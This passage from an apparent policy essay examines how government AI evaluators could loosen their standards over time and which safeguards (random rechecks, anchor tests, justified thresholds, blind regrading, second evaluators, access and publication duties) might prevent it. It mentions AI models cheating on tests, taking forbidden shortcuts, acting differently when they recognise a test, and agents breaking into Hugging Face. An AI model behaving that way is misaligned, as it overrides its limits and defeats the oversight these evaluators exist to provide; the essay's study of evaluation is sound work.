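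The executive order called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the center had stopped publishing, which was broadly right about American models but not about Chinese ones. The news list of NIST, the center's parent agency, includes these assessments of particular models:

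| Model | Company's country | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, with the UK institute | United States | December 2024 |
| Several DeepSeek models | China | 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | After its release in June 2026 |
| Kimi K3, with the UK institute | China | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | After its release in August 2026 |

So the center kept assessing Chinese models in public after the June order. It has also issued two guidance documents under its new name, one on preparing for incidents during training and testing and a draft on uplift studies. But every model on the list since the center's relaunch in June 2025 is Chinese, so its public silence about American models began well before the order. In August 2026 members of Congress asked why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. The center may have been about to publish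 something on American models, or it may have shared such findings in other ways.

Some explanations for the pattern are innocent. Anyone can download these Chinese models, so the center can test them without a company's permission and has no trade secrets to protect. A detailed report on a private American model could also help foreign attackers. But confidentiality can't be the whole explanation, because the UK institute also depends on voluntary access and still publishes critical findings about American models.

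In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, the two bodies used leading American models as the baseline and found that the Chinese model trailed them on cyber ability. A series of such reports shows how far Chinese models are behind, but not whether the American models have become more dangerous.

The White House finalized its new voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but still hadn't released it on 10 September, CBS News reported. The framework might contain thresholds, but outsiders couldn't check whether officials had changed them or applied them to a particular model.

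### A standard can move without pressure from a company

The White House had been taking control of the center since the spring. In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, to manage the center jointly, according to the account Reuters relayed in October. That month, the center's new director lost the job within days. Under the October plan, the three senior officials moving to the White House would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official said there had been problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

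In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it needs because its budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's.

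Theories of capture start with a company that wants leniency, but nobody has shown that any company asked for these changes. OpenAI had called for a stronger center a week before the Journal's report, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Such statements are easy to make, and a company might say something else in private. Companies also benefit when the government doesn't publish its findings about their models. But the evidence here concerns only what officials did, which would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

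In the same month as the order to stop publishing, the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models because it was worried about cyberattacks, so the order doesn't show that it had become relaxed about the risks. The center's private judgments may therefore be as strict as before, or stricter. Its reporting did change, but too abruptly to count as drift in the usual sense. The effect on the public is still much the same as drift, because an independent researcher who wants to know whether the center's view of American models has loosened since 2024 has almost nothing to compare.

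Britain has no strong protection against a similar order. The UK institute is part of a government department, as the US center is, and its founding paper gives it no power to publish against a minister's wishes. It has been able to speak plainly under ministers who wanted to hear about the risks. A later government that saw its reports as an obstacle to investment could tell it to stop, perhaps at short notice.

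### What outsiders can't learn from published reports

If the UK institute privately advised a company to delay a model, the public would see only a later release if the company agreed, and might see no sign of the advice if it refused. The lack of any public advice against a release therefore doesn't show whether the institute gives such advice every month or has never given it.

Outsiders can't compare drafts with published versions either. A manager may have changed a tester's "dangerous" to "concerning", for good or bad reasons. The public learned that managers at the New York Fed had weakened findings in this way only after a confidential report was released. The UK institute's reports are blunt enough that heavy editing seems unlikely, but readers can't rule it out for the milder findings.

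Published reports also leave out whatever staff noticed and thought too minor to mention. AISI may be able to find out whether this happened before the July incident, because it said in August that it was auditing its past evaluations for similar behavior that might have gone unnoticed. If the audit finds earlier cases in records that nobody read at the time, that would point to poor monitoring, which the institute has already promised to fix. If someone had read the records and moved on, that would be evidence that staff were getting used to such behavior before July.

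## Which safeguards keep a standard from moving?

An evaluator can drift in what it measures, what alarms it, what it reports and what it recommends, and no single safeguard covers all four. The best-supported safeguard mainly protects reporting, and the evidence for it comes from a trial at polluting factories in western India.

### Auditors the factory can't choose

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid for the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and picked about half at random for the new system:

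| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, about 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing extra | Higher pay, from the second year |

The old price was less than the cost of a proper audit, which suggests that some auditors never took the readings. When the colleges repeated readings at plants under the old system, auditors had falsely reported 29% of the readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

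Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them. So the improvement came from the new arrangement and not just from more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very high readings under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

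The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat readings do little good, for example, if a plant can still hire a lenient auditor next year.

The government already pays for the UK institute's work, but a developer still decides whether the institute gets a model before release. Random assignment would be hard to copy while each country has only one such institute.

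Repeating measurements would be easier. A separate team could rerun a random fifth of the institute's tests without telling the original testers which ones. If staff had understated five results, the second team would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of rerunning at least one of them. For ten results, the chance would be about 89%.

Rerunning an evaluation can check its score, but it can't determine whether the score should alarm anyone. The Gujarat auditors didn't have to make that judgment because each pollutant had a legal limit. The trial also lasted only two years and involved auditors who had a reason to misreport, so it provides little evidence about honest staff who gradually get used to what they see.

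### Should evaluators rotate?

Gujarat barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still misreported. Rotating auditors is therefore a weak protection if the company still picks and pays the next one.

Rotating evaluators may help a little. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analyzed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They found that audit teams cited 4% fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5, when at least one member had audited the same factory before. Teams also cited 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit.

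These comparisons are fairly good evidence because they follow the same factories over time and allow for the general decline in violations from one audit to the next. The auditing company also assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. But nobody knew the true number of violations, so the study can't prove that the returning auditors missed any.

Experience had a larger effect in the other direction. By the study's estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would cite roughly 13% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had two. An employer that replaced its experienced auditors with novices would lose more than it gained from fresh eyes. It could avoid this by moving experienced auditors between factories.

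Similarly, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, stations inspectors at nuclear plants and limits how many years each may stay at one site. The drawback is greater there, because the plant loses an inspector who knows its reactor in detail.

An AI evaluator could likewise assign each lead tester to a different company's model next time. That would weaken personal ties and take little effort. It would do less to reduce habituation, because a tester who has watched one company's models cheat for two years will hardly be shocked when another's do.

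### Tests that stay the same

Anchor tests protect measurement because an evaluator runs them unchanged on every model, so nobody can make a new model look safer by choosing new tasks or conditions. The evaluator still needs harder tests and larger computing budgets as well.

The evaluator has to keep the tasks secret, or developers may train their models on them, even by accident. But secrecy can also create problems. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which six AI developers competed on 13 benchmarks. When the benchmarks became private, the gap between a model's score and how well it served users shrank on ten and widened on three. The simulated private tests weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones and sometimes rewarded the wrong skills. Whether this happens in real markets is only a hypothesis, but an evaluator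 could easily check whether its secret tasks measure the same thing as the tasks they replace.

Tests of behavior could stay useful longer than tests of ability. Suppose an evaluator keeps 500 tasks that each offer a forbidden shortcut. A very capable model could take the shortcut in 2% of them or in 40%, so the test can remain informative as models improve. The greater risk is that models learn to recognize the test and behave well only during it.

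Anchor tests take few resources to run, but they produce dull results for years, and a busy team will want to drop them. It would help if the power to retire one belonged only to someone outside the team.

### Thresholds that need reasons to change

A threshold protects judgments about which results are alarming and what to recommend. The UK institute already writes a plan before it tests each model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators also record and justify every later change to such a plan, and that reports separate the planned tests from any the evaluator added. To prevent drift, evaluators would also have to record and justify changes from one model's plan to the next.

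Suppose an evaluator sets a threshold of 5 unsanctioned actions per 1,000 tasks. It then learns that half the actions it counted were harmless side effects of the test, and raises the threshold to 10. The next model takes 8 per 1,000. If the evaluator reports results against both thresholds for a year, readers can see that the model passes only because of the change and judge whether the reason for the change is good enough.

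A good reason for loosening a threshold would be specific. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation should make developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, for instance that testers had brought out a model's full ability. An evaluator that loosened a threshold could likewise publish and defend its reasoning by naming the assumption that turned out to be wrong.

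The US government's threshold for cyber ability is classified. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the executive order of June 2026 gives the director of the National Security Agency authority both to set the standards and to decide which models meet them. The memo suggests that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money, should assess the models first. That would let someone outside the agency notice a change in the standard, even if the public couldn't.

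Thresholds also have drawbacks. An early one may be badly wrong, and an evaluator that has to defend every change may keep it too long. A published threshold also gives developers something to aim just below, as the Gujarat readings show. The evaluator should therefore publish the full result, including how close the model came to the threshold, and be suspicious if many models score just below it.

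### Grading old transcripts again

None of these measures shows whether the staff themselves have become harder to alarm. An evaluator could find out by having staff regrade old transcripts without telling them how old the transcripts are.

Suppose that in 2024 staff rated 100 transcripts for how alarming the model's behavior was, on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2026 someone outside the testing team removes the dates and model names, mixes these transcripts with 100 new ones and asks current staff to grade them all. The averages might look like this:

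| Transcripts from | Grade given at the time | Blind grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 2026 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The recorded grades rose by 1 point in two years. But when the same people grade the old and new behavior together, the new behavior comes out 2.5 points worse. The standard has loosened by 1.5 points, and the evaluator's records show less than half of the real increase.

Chance is unlikely to explain a shift this large. If a second grade typically differs from the first by about 2 points on a single transcript, the average over 100 transcripts would be uncertain by only about 0.2 points.

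The 2024 transcripts might look mild only because staff see them next to worse ones. To check this, the evaluator could have another group of staff grade the old transcripts alone. Staff may also have learned since 2024 that some of the behavior is harmless, so graders should write down their reasons for outsiders to examine. The evaluator could also train newcomers on the written criteria from 2024 and have them grade the old transcripts. If newcomers gave scores of about 6 while long-serving staff gave 4.5, habituation would be the most likely explanation. But newcomers have also read two more years of AI news, so this comparison might miss some of the drift.

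Graders might recognize older models by their clumsier work. The evaluator could ask graders to guess the year of each transcript, and could leave out the transcripts that most of them date correctly. It could also slip old transcripts into the ordinary workload. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this kind of hidden test for AI evaluators, to check whether they work as well in routine cases as in an exam. Forensic laboratories already test their staff's proficiency.

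The UK institute has kept thousands of transcripts, so it could have staff regrade old ones without new access to any model. At half an hour per transcript, 200 of them would take each grader about 100 hours. Neither the UK institute nor the US center appears to have published the results of any such regrading. There is no direct evidence that regrading would make staff stricter, but it would measure a kind of drift that can't be detected from published reports.

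### A second evaluator

Two evaluators that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes, and outsiders can compare their strictness, as economists did with the alternating bank examinations. The benefit depends on how differently the two work. Suppose each misses a serious problem 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 4% of the time. If in 10% of cases they share a method that can't find the problem, both will miss it about 11% of the time.

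The second figure is probably more realistic for AI. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and company staff often share social circles and ideas about risk. The open internet access behind the July incident, for instance, was common practice. A second evaluator should therefore have different funders and some staff from other fields, and both evaluators should finish their reports before seeing each other's.

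The joint tests by the British and American bodies help them share expertise, but they don't provide this kind of check. Both bodies also rely on the same few companies. A second evaluator costs money and takes up a developer's time, and every additional group with access to an unreleased model makes a leak more likely.

### A right to test and a duty to publish

A legal right of access would limit a company's ability to punish an evaluator for a blunt report. The European Union's AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, more power than the UK institute or the US center. The Office can demand information about general-purpose models, and it can test them itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

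These enforcement powers have applied only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell how firmly the AI Office will use them. Because the EU's cybersecurity agency is separate from the AI Office, its lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in September doesn't show that the new powers failed. The law covers models on the European market, so a company could respond by launching there later.

Companies can also obey an access law while giving evaluators as little as possible. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access. A company could object to a request only if it offered an alternative, much as platforms can under the EU's Digital Services Act. If information was still missing, the evaluator would say in its report what it couldn't assess. A company that withheld evidence would then risk a public finding of "insufficient evidence."

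A duty to publish protects reporting, even when a minister would prefer silence. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluator tested, the result and its limits. The law could also require a government evaluator to publish a list of every completed test, perhaps after a delay.

Neither measure would stop managers from softening a report before publication. The evaluator could keep the testers' original rating and the reason for any later change, and show both to an outside reviewer. But staff might put less in writing if they expected others to read it. Publishing more could also make companies less willing to volunteer information.

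### Who would the new evaluators depend on?

Several proposals from 2026 would bring in more outside evaluators, most of them private, who could act as a second check on government testers. Some of these proposals would also have a government body supervise the private evaluators, so that body's standards would still matter.

| Proposal | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who could still put pressure on it |
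|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Sometimes the company | The company |
| Frontier AI auditing | Usually the company | Usually the company, for now | The company and the body that accredits auditors |
| Independent verification organizations with a shared fund | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | The administrator and the licensing body |
| A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies, through voluntary fees | Companies that could leave, and politicians |

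Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company, with access close to that of its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them on the grounds that a test of the finished model can't catch what happens earlier in development, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The argument is strong, and it applies to government testers who see a model only days before release.

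In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

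More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organizations. It called for evaluators to have full control over their reports, for companies to use several evaluators, and for a ban on payments that depend on the findings. These conditions address direct payment and editing better than they address an evaluator's wish to be invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman argues that the forum's earlier independence rules had the same weakness, because they can't stop the prospect of future access from influencing a current evaluation. He also objects, in the first part of the critique, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), that many of the forum's members share funders and staff with the AI industry.

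Embedding evaluators is therefore likely to improve measurement but also make them more dependent on the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly, which would be a partial remedy. Outsiders could then at least hold both the developer and the evaluator to a written claim.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of whole companies, including their security and internal use of AI. They define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Audit findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, so nobody could rely on a reassuring report about an old model to judge its successor. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

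Companies would probably still pay for most of these audits at first, though Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. That would reduce each auditor's freedom to be lenient. But the nonprofit could drift too, and its leniency would affect every auditor it oversees.

Independent verification organizations are licensed bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve such bodies but doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits starting in 2028. Neither law would by itself stop a company from seeking out a lenient auditor.

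Kalkar and colleagues prefer a version closer to the Gujarat system. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a shared fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would go to repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. This would remove most of the evaluators' financial dependence on any one company, but they would depend on the administrator for work, so someone would have to check that the administrator didn't favor agreeable evaluators.

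The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Companies would join and pay voluntarily. That makes the plan easier to start, but a company that disliked its auditors could threaten to leave. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has a similar weakness. Kalkar and colleagues point out that its money sits in an irrevocable trust, but it still needs Meta to add more. The clearinghouse would also replace some of the dependence on companies with dependence on politicians, and the proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence.

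There is little evidence yet on how such arrangements would work for AI. Dave and colleagues simulated an evaluator that earns money from the companies it grades. Companies could pay for early access to new tests and for the right to submit up to ten versions of a model in each round and have the best score count. Even if ten versions were equally good, luck alone would make the best score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

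The results didn't fully match the researchers' hypothesis that customers would move toward developers that invested in safety. In the two runs where language models made the companies' decisions, one company gained about 8 percentage points of market share while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety. Market concentration fell in these two runs but rose on average in 30 runs that used fixed rules, and neither change was large enough to rule out chance. In both language-model runs, scores overstated users' satisfaction slightly more than they had without the payments, as the researchers expected.

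Two runs are too few to settle anything, and the simulated evaluator was a business. It faced neither of the pressures that matter most for the UK institute, the risk of losing access and the tendency to get used to alarming results.

A government could learn more from a randomized trial. There are too few frontier models to copy Gujarat's comparison of hundreds of industrial plants, but one institute runs hundreds of tests. It could choose half of them at random, warn staff that another team might rerun any test in that half, and secretly rerun a sample from both halves. If the original results were more accurate in the half with the warning, the institute would know that its staff needed the checks.
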